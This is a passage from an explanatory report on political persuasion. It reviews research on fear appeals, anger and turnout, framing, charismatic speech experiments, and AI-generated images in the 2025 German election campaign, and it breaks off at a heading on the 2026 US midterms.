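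The size of these effects is uncertain. Only 63 people saw the frightening version, so 26 points is about 16 people. The advertisements were also not very frightening. The threatening pictures and music raised average anxiety from 0.56 to 1.00 on a four-point scale.

The choice of election may matter more. Both candidates were Democrats, so viewers couldn't choose between them by party, and only 30% could name a choice before they saw the advertisement. Undecided voters like these are unusually easy to persuade. In a contest between parties, many more people would already have a preferred candidate.

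### Fear and anger

A threat can make people angry as well as afraid. Psychologists who study appraisal, or how people interpret a situation, distinguish the two emotions by certainty and blame. Albertson and Gadarian explain that people feel anxious when a threat is uncertain and seems out of their control. People feel angry when they are certain that something is blocking their goals and they blame someone for the harm. Marsh's advertisement gives no reason for the emergency department's closure. If the narrator added that the mayor had agreed to it to pay for new offices, more viewers would probably get angry.

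Valentino, Brader and colleagues (2011), in *Election night's alright for fighting*, predicted that anger would increase political participation more than anxiety or enthusiasm. They asked people to write about something in the last presidential campaign that had made them feel one of the three emotions, then asked about five activities: wearing a campaign button, volunteering, attending a rally, talking to others and donating money. According to the University of Michigan's summary, *Anger motivates people to vote, study shows (2011)*, anger raised participation in each by nearly a third, while anxiety and enthusiasm did not. Anger was also linked to participation in a 2008 survey and in national election surveys from 1980 to 2004.

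None of the five activities was voting, despite the summary's title. The results also depend on self-reports, and emotional people may exaggerate. Phillips and Plutzer (2023), in *Reassessing the Effects of Emotions on Turnout*, checked this against official voting records. In four surveys between 3 and 15 months before the 2018 US midterm elections, they asked 4,000 Americans what made them proud, angry, hopeful and worried, and how strongly. They matched 2,393 of the respondents to the records.

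Worry predicted turnout after controlling for whether people had voted in 2016 (p = 0.013). The evidence was weaker for enthusiasm (p = 0.08) and anger (p = 0.11), although the differences between the three emotions could easily be due to chance. When people were asked how they felt about politics rather than the news, anger predicted turnout too. Among people who hadn't voted in 2016, the predicted chance of voting rose from 12% at middling anger to 19% at maximum anger, with the same increase for worry.

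Anger and enthusiasm better predicted who would falsely claim to have voted. Among people who had voted in neither election, going from middling to maximum enthusiasm raised the predicted chance of a false claim from 31% to 55%. The same increase in anger raised it from 23% to 36%. Brader's 29-point increase in intention to vote may therefore overstate how many more people would have voted.

Phillips and Plutzer didn't assign emotions at random, so something else, such as closer attention to politics, might explain both the worry and the voting. Field experiments avoid this problem. *Field Experiments Invoking Gloating Villains to Increase Voter Participation* tested messages in which a political opponent gloats about the recipient's failure to vote. The messages raised turnout by about 1.7 percentage points. In a related survey, people expected to feel angrier if they received such a message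 and then failed to vote. This is better evidence that anger can increase voting, but the effect is far smaller than a third.

Anger also has drawbacks for campaigners. Kim, Muraoka and colleagues cite research in which it lowered trust in government. Its effects may also depend on external efficacy, the belief that political leaders and institutions will respond to the public. PsyPost's *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored* describes a study of the 2024 US presidential election that found the link between anger and support for violence mainly among people who lacked this belief. An advertisement that angers people while convincing them that politicians never listen may not win many votes.

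### Whom anxious people trust

Anxious people often look for someone to protect them. Albertson and Gadarian argue in *Anxiety and Democratic Citizenship* that trusting an expert or a leader helps people cope with a threat they can't deal with alone. Someone who feels helpless about Millbrook's hospital can feel better by trusting Marsh to save it. This response has no obvious place in Witte's model, and it lets a candidate appeal to fear even though a single vote does little about the threat.

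But anxiety increases trust only in some people and institutions. In Albertson and Gadarian's studies, anxiety about public health increased trust in doctors and federal health agencies. Anxiety about immigration increased trust in Republican politicians, even among Democrats, and reduced trust in Democratic ones, including President Obama. Americans have tended to think Republicans handle immigration better, which political scientists call owning the issue. On climate change, which Democrats own, anxious people in both parties were more supportive of Democratic policies. Marsh's advertisement could frighten people into voting for her opponent if they trust the opponent's party more on health.

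The source of the anxiety matters too. When Democrats listed their own worries about immigration, their policy views moved closer to those of anxious Republicans. But their views on restricting immigration didn't change when they watched advertisements about its supposed harm, with evocative images and scary music. Albertson and Gadarian conclude that anxiety persuades best when the attempt to persuade is less obvious.

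They also question how open-minded anxiety makes people. In their experiment, people anxious about immigration chose more news stories on the subject, as affective intelligence theory predicts, but they preferred the threatening ones. Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to read these stories, but only anxious Republicans were more likely to remember and agree with them. Brader's fear cues may have overcome earlier preferences so easily because his participants were choosing between two members of the same party.

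### How emphasis framing works

Framing affects whether voters become anxious or angry, because campaigns can use it to tell them what caused a problem and who is to blame. Researchers call this emphasis framing, as distinct from equivalence framing, which means stating the same fact in two ways, such as a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate.

In a 1997 experiment, Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students television news about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Some saw a report that treated the rally as a question of free speech, and others saw one about the risk of disorder. Those who saw the free-speech report were more willing to let the Klan hold its rally.

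The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman explain such results by treating an attitude as a weighted sum of evaluations. Each consideration has an evaluation (how good or bad the proposal looks in that respect) and a weight (how much that respect matters to the person at the time). The weights add up to 1.

Suppose a town is voting on limits to new building. A tenant named Priya rates the limits +4 for protecting the countryside and −3 for raising house prices. If she weights them equally, her attitude is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−3) = +0.5, so she is slightly in favour. A campaign about vanishing fields might raise the weight of the countryside to 0.8, which would make her attitude 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−3) = +2.6. If a campaign about rents raised the weight of house prices to 0.8 instead, her attitude would be −1.6. Neither campaign has told her anything new or changed either rating.

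Her landlord, Tom, also likes the countryside (+4) and would be glad if prices rose (+3), so the campaign about fields moves his attitude only from 3.5 to 3.8. Frames should therefore have the most effect on people with mixed feelings, and little on people whose considerations all favor the same side.

A frame's effect also depends on how credible the audience finds its source. In experiments Druckman published in 2001, frames changed opinions when they came from sources participants found credible, such as the *New York Times*, but not when they came from the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. Knowledge can strengthen or weaken a frame's effect, because well-informed people see more readily why a consideration is relevant but are also more likely to have made up their minds.

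Anxiety may make frames more powerful, according to research that Albertson and Gadarian cite. Frames can also be hard to notice. Shankaran and colleagues give the example of a claim that refugees will destroy the country "again." The word implies that refugees have destroyed it before, and a listener who disputes the prediction may not challenge that assumption.

### Rival frames and the passage of time

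Both campaigns in Priya's town would be trying to reach her. *adambrown.info's Chong and Druckman*, a set of notes on their 2007 experiments, explains that most earlier researchers had compared people who saw one frame with people who saw none. Chong and Druckman thought this comparison exaggerated the importance of framing. For each issue, they used a strong and a weak frame on each side and randomly assigned people to different combinations.

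When people saw strong frames from both sides, their opinions ended up close to those of people who had seen neither. When they saw a strong frame from one side and a weak one from the other, opinions moved towards the side with the strong frame, and the weak frame sometimes added to that shift. Repeating a frame made little difference. So a campaign can't make up for a poor argument by using it more often, and a good argument has less effect once the opponent has one too.

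Competing frames cancel each other out only if people see them at about the same time. In later experiments, published in 2010, Chong and Druckman left a gap between the rival messages. The effect of the first message had usually faded by the time the second arrived, so the second had more influence. The exception was people who formed a firm opinion when they saw the first message, who tended to keep that opinion. For most voters, then, the last advertisement before polling day has an advantage over an equally good one from a month earlier.

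In a 2022 meta-analysis, Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner pooled 138 political framing experiments and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were much smaller when frames competed. The gap between attitudes and behaviour resembles the one in the 1953 dental experiment, and it is a bad sign for campaigners who need people to turn out.

### From the laboratory to the campaign

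Effects in experiments like these are probably smaller in real campaigns. Participants have agreed to take part, usually see only one side's message, and often answer questions within minutes, whereas voters at home can look away and also hear from the other side. Brader made his experiment more realistic by placing his advertisements in a news programme and using a real election, but he still measured the effects immediately. He warned that bursts of motivation are likely to fade and that rival advertisements would challenge any persuasion. He considered laboratory experiments good for establishing cause and effect, but not for estimating how large an effect is in the real world.

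The effects of campaign advertising can fade quickly. During Texas Governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised where and when about $2 million of broadcast advertising would run. The television advertisements strongly affected which candidate voters preferred, but the effect had all but disappeared a week later. Large effects in the laboratory are therefore compatible with the mostly small estimates of campaign advertising's average effect.

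Campaigns can respond by repeating their advertisements, as Brader notes, or by running them just before the vote. Producing more versions is also easier than in 1998, when he needed a digital editing lab and a professional narrator. AI tools can now generate frightening pictures on request, though the opponent can use them too.

A small effect can still matter in a close election. If 10,000 of Marsh's supporters received a message that raised turnout by 1.7 percentage points, about 170 more of them would vote. That is less than the 212-vote margin in Millbrook's last election, but enough to decide a slightly closer one.

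## How charismatic speech affects an audience

Elena Marsh's advertisement asks people to vote for her but gives them little reason to believe in her. A charismatic speech might give them one. Researchers disagree about whether charisma lies in how a candidate speaks or in how listeners already see the candidate. The answer affects which voters Marsh could reach.

### A relationship or a set of techniques

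If Weber was right that charisma depends on followers' recognition, the same speech could thrill one crowd and bore another, so research into a leader's success should study the followers. *The Irresistible Allure of Charismatic Leaders?* (Metz and Plesz, 2025) did this with a survey of Hungarian voters.

Antonakis and colleagues define charisma as signalling, which puts the emphasis on the speaker instead. Voters can't directly observe whether Marsh is clever or committed, so they judge by how she talks. Engelbert, Van Elk and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Charismatic Leadership Tactics and Inconsistent Messages*, explain that this might be reasonable because it takes intelligence to come up with good metaphors and stories, and because a leader who makes stirring promises and then does nothing will lose followers. But the signal is only useful to voters if it is hard to fake, and a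 speechwriter, or now an AI model, can fake a good deal of it.

The signalling account also implies that people can learn to be charismatic, which would make little sense if charisma were a rare gift.

### The twelve tactics

Antonakis and colleagues list nine verbal tactics and three non-verbal ones. The first nine rows of the table, read in order, form a short speech that Marsh might give.

| Tactic | Marsh's speech | Intended effect |
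|---|---|---|
| Story or anecdote | "In January my neighbour Joe got his daughter to our emergency department in six minutes, and she lived." | Gives people a picture to remember, with a moral |
| Metaphor | "That department is this town's heartbeat." | Simplifies the message and makes it easy to recall |
| Rhetorical question | "What happens to the next child if it stops?" | Makes people want to hear the answer |
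| Moral conviction | "It is wrong to balance a budget on a child's life." | Directs attention to what is right |
| Sentiments of the group | "I know you're tired of hearing that nothing can be done." | Helps listeners identify with the leader |
| Contrast | "They want to manage the closure. We want to stop it." | Separates what people should do from what they shouldn't |
| High goal | "We will keep every bed open, day and night." | Gives people a target and makes them feel competent |
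| Three-part list | "We'll march, we'll petition and we'll vote." | Gives an impression of completeness |
| Confidence in the goal | "We saved the fire station, and we can save this." | Persuades people that the goal is within reach |
| Gestures | Marsh points towards the hospital | Reinforce the words and convey her feelings |
| Facial expressions | She looks grave during the story and smiles at the end | As for gestures |
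| Animated voice | She speaks softly about the child and loudly about the march | As for gestures |

Like the advertisement, this speech is a fear appeal, but it also gives people some reason to think that they could succeed. Confidence that a goal is achievable seems very similar to Witte's perceived efficacy, although this is an inference that Antonakis and colleagues don't make. Marsh still hasn't explained what power a mayor has over a hospital, so a sceptical listener may enjoy the speech but remain unconvinced.

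### Stuffing envelopes for a children's hospital

In November 2013, Birmingham Children's Hospital in England needed about 30,000 fundraising letters put into envelopes. Antonakis and colleagues hired temporary workers through an employment agency and told them only afterwards that the job was also an experiment. The workers came to the agency in small groups for instructions, heard a five-minute speech about why the work mattered, and took the materials home. They returned the finished envelopes the next day.

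The same professional actor gave every speech. Some groups of workers heard a standard speech with 16 verbal tactics in 41 sentences, while others heard a charismatic version with 44 tactics in 48 sentences. The two speeches had the same number of words and very similar content, and the researchers matched them on moral conviction. All the workers earned a fixed £28.40. A third set of groups heard the standard speech but could also earn 12p for each envelope beyond the first 220.

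| | Workers | Envelopes per worker | Cost per envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard speech | 35 | 231 | 12.3p |
| Charismatic speech | 41 | 271 | 10.5p |
| Standard speech and bonus | 30 | 278 | 13.4p |

The charismatic speech increased output by 17%, nearly as much as the bonus did (20%), without adding to the wage bill. Spot checks of three envelopes per worker showed no loss of quality.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 34%. When the researchers allowed for possible influence between workers in the same session, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). However, five workers dropped out after hearing the standard speech and none after the charismatic one. Counting the dropouts as having completed no envelopes raises the estimated effect from 40 envelopes to 58.

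It is also unclear why the speech worked. When Antonakis and colleagues showed the two versions to about 300 people online, viewers rated the charismatic one as more charismatic (5.4 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale), but it didn't make the task seem more meaningful or arouse different emotions. That may be because watching a video at home is less moving than sitting in front of a speaker. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the common assumption that charismatic speech works by stirring people's feelings.

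### Cooperation in the laboratory

Antonakis and colleagues then used a public goods game, a standard test of whether people will cooperate when they could gain more individually by not cooperating. Each player in a group of four receives 20 points per round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. Every point in the pool gives each player 0.4 points. If everyone puts in all 20 points, each player finishes the round with 0.4 × 80 = 32. But a player who keeps everything while the other three put in everything finishes with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44.

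The group does best if everyone contributes, yet each player does best by contributing nothing. Voting poses a similar problem, because a supporter of Marsh who doesn't vote still benefits if others elect her and she saves the hospital.

Students in Lausanne watched a video in which an actor urged them to contribute points to a shared pool, then played ten rounds. After each round, they saw what the others had contributed. *Experiments on Charisma*, by Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues, describes this setup and provides the videos and transcripts. In the second and third experiments, each point in the pool also produced a small donation to a children's hospital. In the third, students left their cubicles to watch the video together, in silence, on a large television.

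| Experiment | How students watched | Average contribution, plain speech | Average contribution, charismatic speech | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (436 students) | Alone | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11%, not significant |
| 2 (300 students) | Alone | 13.6 | 13.9 | 2%, not significant |
| 3 (228 students) | Together | 13.6 | 16.1 | 19%, significant |

Some students in the first experiment saw no speech and contributed 7.9 points on average. Students who saw the charismatic speech contributed 42% more than this group, but 11% more than students who saw a plainer speech. A campaign that already has a competent speech should expect a gain closer to 11%.

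In the third experiment, the charismatic speech made little difference in the first round of the game, and its effect became significant only from round three. Contributions usually fall as the game goes on, and they seemed to fall more slowly after the charismatic speech. Antonakis and colleagues think that hearing the speech together gave the students a sense of shared identity, which kept them cooperating. They doubt that the speech worked by changing what students expected of others, because the two groups' expectations didn't differ significantly at the start.

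Watching together may matter less than the table suggests. The researchers ran the three experiments at different times, so participants weren't randomly assigned to watch alone or in company. The difference in the charisma effect between the second and third experiments was only marginally significant (p = 0.099).

The experiments have other limits, most of which Antonakis and colleagues acknowledge. They changed many tactics at once, so they can't tell which ones worked. The tasks were short and simple, and the causes were uncontroversial. Nobody gave a rival speech against raising money for sick children, whereas Marsh's opponent will respond to what Marsh says about hospitals.

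Charisma may be weaker in writing than in person. In a separate study, students wrote messages encouraging others to contribute to the shared pool, and the researchers rewrote them to include more charismatic tactics, but this had no effect on contributions. But Antonakis and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a short charismatic text made online workers put in more effort, so it is too early to conclude that writing can't be charismatic.

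In a dissertation, Hausfeld pooled eight experiments with 1,002 people and found that charismatic signals improved people's opinions of a leader by d = 0.20 and increased donations. The effect on opinions is small by the usual rule of thumb, but together the eight experiments included far more people than the envelope experiment.

### Charisma and attention to facts

Engelbert, van Elk and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of charismatic leaders on followers' memory, error detection, persuasion*, proposed that listeners take charisma as a sign that a leader is reliable, and so make less effort to process the details of what they hear. This would benefit a charismatic politician with weak arguments.

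In one experiment, 100 participants watched an actor give a charismatic or neutral speech about climate change. The speech contained 15 dry but accurate facts and four errors, such as the claim that wind is a fossil fuel. Participants then saw 30 accurate statements and judged whether each had been in the speech. Those who had watched the charismatic version were right 62% of the time, compared with 66% for the neutral version. Guessing would give 50%. The difference amounts to about one statement in 30, so charisma had little effect on how well participants recognized what they had heard.

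Participants caught only about a third of the errors, and charisma made no significant difference to how many they caught. The study was small and the researchers found the evidence inconclusive, so charismatic speakers may still get away with more errors.

In a second experiment, Engelbert and colleagues asked 140 people whether each of 20 facts from a speech persuaded them, and invited them to donate part of their €8 payment to an environmental group.

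| | Neutral speech | Charismatic speech |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that people found persuasive | 60% | 56% |
| Average donation | €2.79 | €2.40 |

Neither difference was significant, and both were the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. But nearly all the participants already believed in climate change, and the facts were uncontroversial, so there wasn't much to persuade them of. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether charisma can persuade someone who disagrees.

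In a 2024 study, Engelbert and colleagues ran two online experiments with 668 people who were concerned about the environment. Participants read statements for and against environmentalism by the head of an environmental organisation. They took longer to read the statements that contradicted the leader's cause, and found them less convincing. The leader's charisma had no effect on reading times. In the second experiment, however, people found the contradictory statements more convincing after a charismatic presentation than after a neutral one.

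If this result holds up, charisma may give leaders some freedom to depart from what their supporters believe. It would also mean that people can notice an inconsistency and still give a charismatic speaker the benefit of the doubt.

### Shared values

Marsh's line about balancing a budget on a child's life will appeal to voters who put public services first, but a voter who thinks the town is wasting money might find it manipulative, however well she delivers it. Researchers use the term "value congruence" for the match between the values a leader expresses and those a listener holds. Many researchers have assumed that charismatic signals attract people who share the leader's values and may repel people who don't.

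In *Are we on the same page?*, Wilms, Bastardoz and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in three preregistered experiments. They measured participants' values, then showed them videotaped speeches that varied in charisma and in the values the leader expressed. Participants judged how charismatic and effective the leader was, and how closely the leader matched their idea of a leader.

The first experiment gave mixed results, but the second and third, which used more polarised rhetoric, supported the assumption. Wilms and colleagues found less consistent evidence that shared values make the charismatic tactics themselves more effective, with some in the first and third experiments but none in the second.

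Polarised rhetoric probably makes it easier for listeners to tell whether a leader is on their side. That would help a candidate who wants to excite her supporters but hurt one who needs to convert her opponents. However, people can admire a speaker without changing their vote, so the participants' judgments of leaders may not show how they would vote.

### Who saw Viktor Orbán as charismatic

In a real election, listeners also know which party the leader belongs to. Metz and Plesz surveyed 1,200 Hungarians about a month before the 2022 parliamentary election, in which Prime Minister Viktor Orbán faced Péter Márki-Zay, the united opposition's candidate. Orbán's party, Fidesz, ran in alliance with the Christian Democrats.

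The respondents rated both men from 1 to 7 on two scales, one for charismatic behaviour, such as having a vision or making sacrifices, and one for emotional attachment to the leader. The averages below follow from Metz and Plesz's regression results.

| | Fidesz alliance voters | Undecided people and non-voters | United Opposition voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbán's charismatic behaviour | 5.9 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
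| Attachment to Orbán | 5.8 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Márki-Zay's charismatic behaviour | 2.9 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Attachment to Márki-Zay | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 |

Each side saw its own leader as much more charismatic, as Weber would have expected. But opposition voters still rated Orbán's charismatic behaviour near the middle of the scale, only slightly lower than undecided people did. They were far more hostile on the emotional scale. Party preference accounted for 32% of the variation in ratings of Orbán's behaviour and 56% of the variation in emotional attachment to him.

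These figures give some support to both accounts of charisma. Opponents seem able to recognise a leader's charismatic behaviour to some extent, as we would expect if it is a signal that anyone can read. But recognising it doesn't make them want to follow the leader, and willingness to follow matters more in an election.

Because this was a survey, it can't show whether party loyalty made people see Orbán as charismatic or his charisma made them loyal to his party. He had also been prime minister for 12 years, and the government dominated the media. A voter's response to an unfamiliar candidate like Marsh would probably depend less on old loyalties, at least until the voter learned her party.

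Metz and Plesz also asked how much political leaders in general influence events. Most respondents thought that leaders were very influential, an attitude that researchers call the romance of leadership. According to the psychologist James Meindl, whom Metz and Plesz quote, faith in leadership comforts people and makes the world seem more controllable. If so, people should want leaders most when they are frightened.

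### Threat and the demand for a leader

Fear and charisma might work better together than separately. If anxious people look for a protector, as Albertson and Gadarian argue, a charismatic leader could give them the sense of efficacy they lack by telling them that the danger can be overcome.

The EPPM makes this idea more precise, although applying it to leaders is an inference. Ruth, the pensioner, was worried about her pension but thought voting was hopeless. If Marsh convinced her that people like her could win, her perceived efficacy would rise and the model would predict that she'd vote. But she might instead trust Marsh to take care of everything, which would control her fear without leading her to vote.

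The best-known experiments on threat and charisma come from terror management theory. According to this theory, people cope with knowing they will die by holding on to beliefs and groups that give their lives meaning. Pyszczynski, Solomon and Greenberg, in *Fatal Attraction*, describe an experiment in which students thought about either their own death or another topic, then read statements from three imaginary candidates for governor.

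| Candidate | Part of the statement | Effect of thinking about death |
|---|---|---|
| Charismatic | "you are part of a special state and a special nation" | Votes rose from 4 to 31 |
| Task-oriented | "I can accomplish all the goals that I set out to do" | No change |
| Relationship-oriented | "each individual can make a difference" | Votes fell significantly |

Only 4% of the 95 students who weren't reminded of death chose the charismatic candidate. The share was much higher among students who were reminded, and loyalty to a familiar politician can't explain the increase because all three candidates were imaginary.

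The result fits the first half of the proposed combination, in which a threat creates demand for a charismatic leader, but it fits the second half badly. If frightened people were looking for efficacy, votes should have shifted to the task-oriented candidate, who promised to get things done, or the relationship-oriented candidate, who told voters that their own efforts mattered. Instead, the candidate who gained votes offered membership of something great. This reading is also an inference, since Pyszczynski and colleagues did not design the experiment to test the EPPM.

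Death is an odd threat to use in testing that model, because a governor can't prevent it. Pyszczynski and colleagues also report that reminders of death don't change how people consciously feel, so the students' reaction may not have been fear in Witte's sense.

Other experiments in the same tradition used a real president. In *Deliver us from Evil*, Landau, Solomon and colleagues (2004) found that thinking about death or the attacks of 11 September 2001 increased Americans' support for George W. Bush. Pyszczynski and colleagues add that this happened among liberals as well as conservatives. In one study, people who had thought about death preferred Bush, while people who had thought about intense pain preferred John Kerry, his Democratic opponent. So the effect doesn't seem to come from unpleasant thoughts in general. But Bush differed from Kerry in much more than charisma, since he was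 the sitting president and his party had made national security its main theme.

A more serious problem is that 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants, failed to reproduce one of terror management theory's classic findings, that reminders of death make Americans more favourable towards someone who praises their country. Richard Klein and colleagues, who reported the results in 2022, found no such effect even in laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers. They didn't repeat the experiment with the three candidates, so its result could still be correct. But that experiment relies on the same kind of reminder, so its jump from 4 votes to 31 now seems to need checking before anyone builds on it.

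Before the 2004 presidential election, Jennifer Merolla, Jennifer Ramos and Elizabeth Zechmeister had some participants think about a terrorist attack and others about good times. Those who thought about terrorism rated Bush as more charismatic. Thinking about terrorism also affected whether people blamed him for failures in Iraq and how willing they were to give their own resources to his campaign, partly by changing how charismatic he seemed.

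Bush was the same for both groups, so the difference must have come from the audience. That is good evidence for Weber's view that followers help to create charisma. Outside the laboratory, leaders may change too. *Charisma under Crisis* (2004) reports that the language of Bush's speeches became more charismatic after the September 11 attacks. His popularity rose at the same time, but it would be hard to say how much of the rise came from his speeches and how much from the public's need for a leader.

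The crisis experiment supports the idea that threats make leaders more attractive, but it doesn't show that leaders supply efficacy. To test that, researchers would have to frighten people, let some of them hear a charismatic speech, and then check whether those listeners felt more able to do something about the danger and whether they acted.

Marsh's warnings about the emergency department could also make the current mayor look more like a leader, if frightened voters turn to whoever is already in charge. Bush was already in office when the crisis made him seem more charismatic, and Metz and Plesz suggest that the war in Ukraine helped Orbán, another incumbent, in 2022.

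## The view that AI strengthens fear and leader imagery

Filming an ambulance stuck in traffic at night takes an ambulance, a road full of cars and a crew. Elena Marsh's campaign could make the same advertisement in an afternoon with an AI video tool. It could also show scenes no crew could film, such as the emergency department empty next March, or give each neighbourhood a version set in its own streets. Some researchers think AI's main effect on political persuasion is that campaigners can afford to use the old methods, which still work, far more.

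### Why cheaper images might matter

According to *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI* (Kruschinski and Votta, 2026), AI cuts the work of making a campaign picture to minutes or seconds, and each extra image costs almost nothing. A conventional picture requires a photographer, a designer, a location and time for editing. The paper adds that campaigners can use AI to adjust faces, lighting and colour to evoke fear or hope, and to change the setting to suit different voters. In *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026), the head of a Democratic fundraising firm says AI can also draft an email as soon as news breaks.

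Research on human campaigners gives some reason to expect this to matter. In Brader's 1998 experiment, frightening pictures and music changed which candidate people preferred even though the words stayed the same. Chong and Druckman found that the later of two rival messages usually has more influence, which favours whoever can respond fastest.

Geise, Luther and colleagues (2025) argue in *A new face of political advertising?* that AI-generated images make populist campaigning more effective because their photorealistic style makes invented scenes feel authentic. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) doubled its vote share in 2025. In *The AfD on Facebook*, the Berlin-based organisation Democracy Reporting International attributes this success to crisis narratives, AI-generated propaganda and strategic fearmongering. Kruschinski and Votta, however, think that worries about AI disrupting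 democracy may be overstated.

Brumfiel (2026) reported in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that many US candidates were using AI to boost their own image as well as to make their opponents look bad. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told PolitiFact that President Trump's administration had made AI imagery seem normal by using it in its regular communication.

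### The German election of 2025

Kruschinski and Votta collected 68,994 Facebook and Instagram posts that 37 German parties published in the four weeks before the federal election of 23 February 2025. They found AI-generated images or video in 945 of the posts (1.4%), from about 400 accounts. The AfD published more than half of the 945. The table compares the AfD with the other major parties and with the minor ones. Some of its figures are calculated from differences that Kruschinski and Votta report.

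| | AfD | Other major parties | Minor parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with AI visuals | 497 | 267 | 181 |
| As a share of all the group's posts | 7.0% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| **Among the posts with AI visuals** | | | |
| Realistic style | 81% | 53% | 66% |
| Negative tone | 69% | 39% | 56% |
| Positive tone | 61% | 82% | 84% |
| People shown as criminals | 6.8% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Any label disclosing AI | 4% | 37% | 4% |

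A post could be both positive and negative, for example by attacking a rival and praising the party that published it.

The AfD's AI posts were more realistic and more negative than those of the other major parties, and the party almost never labelled them. This is roughly what one would expect if it were using AI to frighten people, but a negative post isn't necessarily a fear appeal, since it may mock someone instead. Images of criminals, the clearest threats, appeared in about 34 of the more than 7,000 posts the AfD published in those weeks. Its AI images showed ordinary citizens far more often (63%).

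Democracy Reporting International examined over 53,000 Facebook posts from more than 950 AfD-affiliated accounts over three months. The posts appealed to fear by presenting crime, migration and economic hardship as threats to Germany's existence, and blamed rival parties for them. After a fatal stabbing in Aschaffenburg in January 2025, the AfD politician Björn Höcke posted an AI-generated image of a dark-skinned man looming behind a group of fair-haired children. The real victim had an immigrant background. Other AI images exaggerated the country's economic decline by showing impoverished cityscapes.

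AI made it possible for Höcke's image to keep the threat of the attack while replacing the victim with children who matched the party's message. A photograph of the aftermath would have had to show the actual people involved. The image also suits a party that campaigns on immigration. In Albertson and Gadarian's American studies, anxiety about immigration increased trust in the party that people already associated with controlling it.

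Geise and colleagues examined a smaller set of accounts more closely, covering 1,868 images and videos that the major parties and their youth organisations posted on Instagram in the six weeks before the election. They classified 68 as AI-generated, none of which carried a label. The AfD had posted 39 of these, and AI images made up around half of what it posted on its party channel.

| What the image mainly showed | Number of images |
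|---|---|
| A symbol or visual metaphor | 32 |
| One or more "ordinary citizens" endorsing the message | 26 |
| A portrait of a politician | 4 |
| A negative stereotype | 4 |
| A compilation of images | 2 |

These figures fit poorly with the idea that AI strengthens leader imagery. The parties mostly used AI to invent supporters, who lend a party credibility only if viewers take them for real people. Kruschinski and Votta found politicians in a larger share of the AI posts they studied, somewhat over a fifth, but some of these politicians were opponents. Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democrats' candidate for chancellor, appeared in 6.2% of the posts. In one AfD image that Geise and colleagues reproduce, two copies of Merz interact under a headline accusing the Christian Democrats of financing terror against themselves. Such an image attacks a rival leader but doesn't make the AfD's own leader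 more attractive.

Both studies probably missed some AI images, and the number could be large. Kruschinski and Votta first ran every image through Sightengine, a commercial detector that gives a score from 0 to 1, and had people check only those scoring at least 0.1. In their own tests, this filter missed about 18% of AI images. But when Geise and colleagues ran Sightengine on images their coders had judged to be AI-generated, the median score was 0.02, so the filter would have discarded at least half of them. The coders may have been wrong about some of these images, and nobody has a definitive list to check against. The AfD's lead over the other major parties in AI image use looks more secure, because both teams found it using different methods.

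### What the engagement figures show

Kruschinski and Votta also compared how many likes, comments and shares the posts received. On average, posts with AI visuals received about 34% more than similar posts without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 56%.

Major and minor parties seemed to benefit equally, although the estimate for minor parties was imprecise. This counts against the hope that cheap images would let minor parties catch up. The established parties still had more followers and better-known names, so the same 34% increase amounted to more for them in absolute terms.

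The AfD's popularity on social media probably doesn't explain the difference, because the statistical model gave each party its own baseline. But the model didn't account for differences in tone or topic among a party's posts, and negative or emotional posts may attract more engagement whether or not they contain AI. A party might also put more effort into the posts it illustrates with AI, or publish them from its most popular accounts. Kruschinski and Votta say their results are descriptive and don't show that AI caused the extra engagement.

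Even if it did, engagement is weak evidence of persuasion, since an angry comment from an opponent adds as much to the total as a supporter's like. The interactions could also come almost entirely from people who already intended to vote for the party. The posts might still help by mobilising these people, but liking a post takes much less effort than voting.

Democracy Reporting International found that some of the AfD posts with the most engagement celebrated a public video call between Elon Musk and Alice Weidel, the party's lead candidate. The party's best-performing content therefore wasn't necessarily artificial, and if anything, these posts are evidence for the appeal of real, famous people.

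### Whether AI changed the message

The AfD used more AI than its main rivals, campaigned on fear and doubled its vote. These facts don't show that AI-generated fear wins votes, because that argument has at least two gaps.

A party that already relies on fear may simply adopt AI sooner. Several established German parties had signed an agreement to label AI content and avoid synthetic impersonations, so they had more to lose from posting a frightening fake. Kruschinski and Votta also point out that the AfD had plenty of money, so it probably chose AI for reasons other than cost. They can't tell whether AI made the AfD's campaign more frightening, because they recorded tone and style only for the AI posts. Answering that question would require comparing the party's AI posts with its other posts, or with what it published before the tools existed.

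The two German content analyses also can't show whether the posts changed votes, because neither measured anyone's opinion or vote, and Geise and colleagues say explicitly that they didn't study effects. Voters in early 2025 were also reacting to real events, including the stabbing in Aschaffenburg and the car attacks in Magdeburg in December and Munich in February. The AfD could have campaigned on all three with ordinary photographs, and Kruschinski and Votta detected no AI visuals in about 93% of its posts.

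Little can be inferred from the relationship between AI use and votes, as the small parties show. The Partei des Fortschritts used AI visuals in 56% of its posts, and Die Heimat, a far-right party, used them in 52%. Every minor party in the study received less than 1.5% of the vote. These parties would have done badly anyway, so their results don't show that AI images are useless. But it would be odd to credit AI with the AfD's success when parties that relied on it much more won so few votes.

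### Advertisements in the 2026 US midterms

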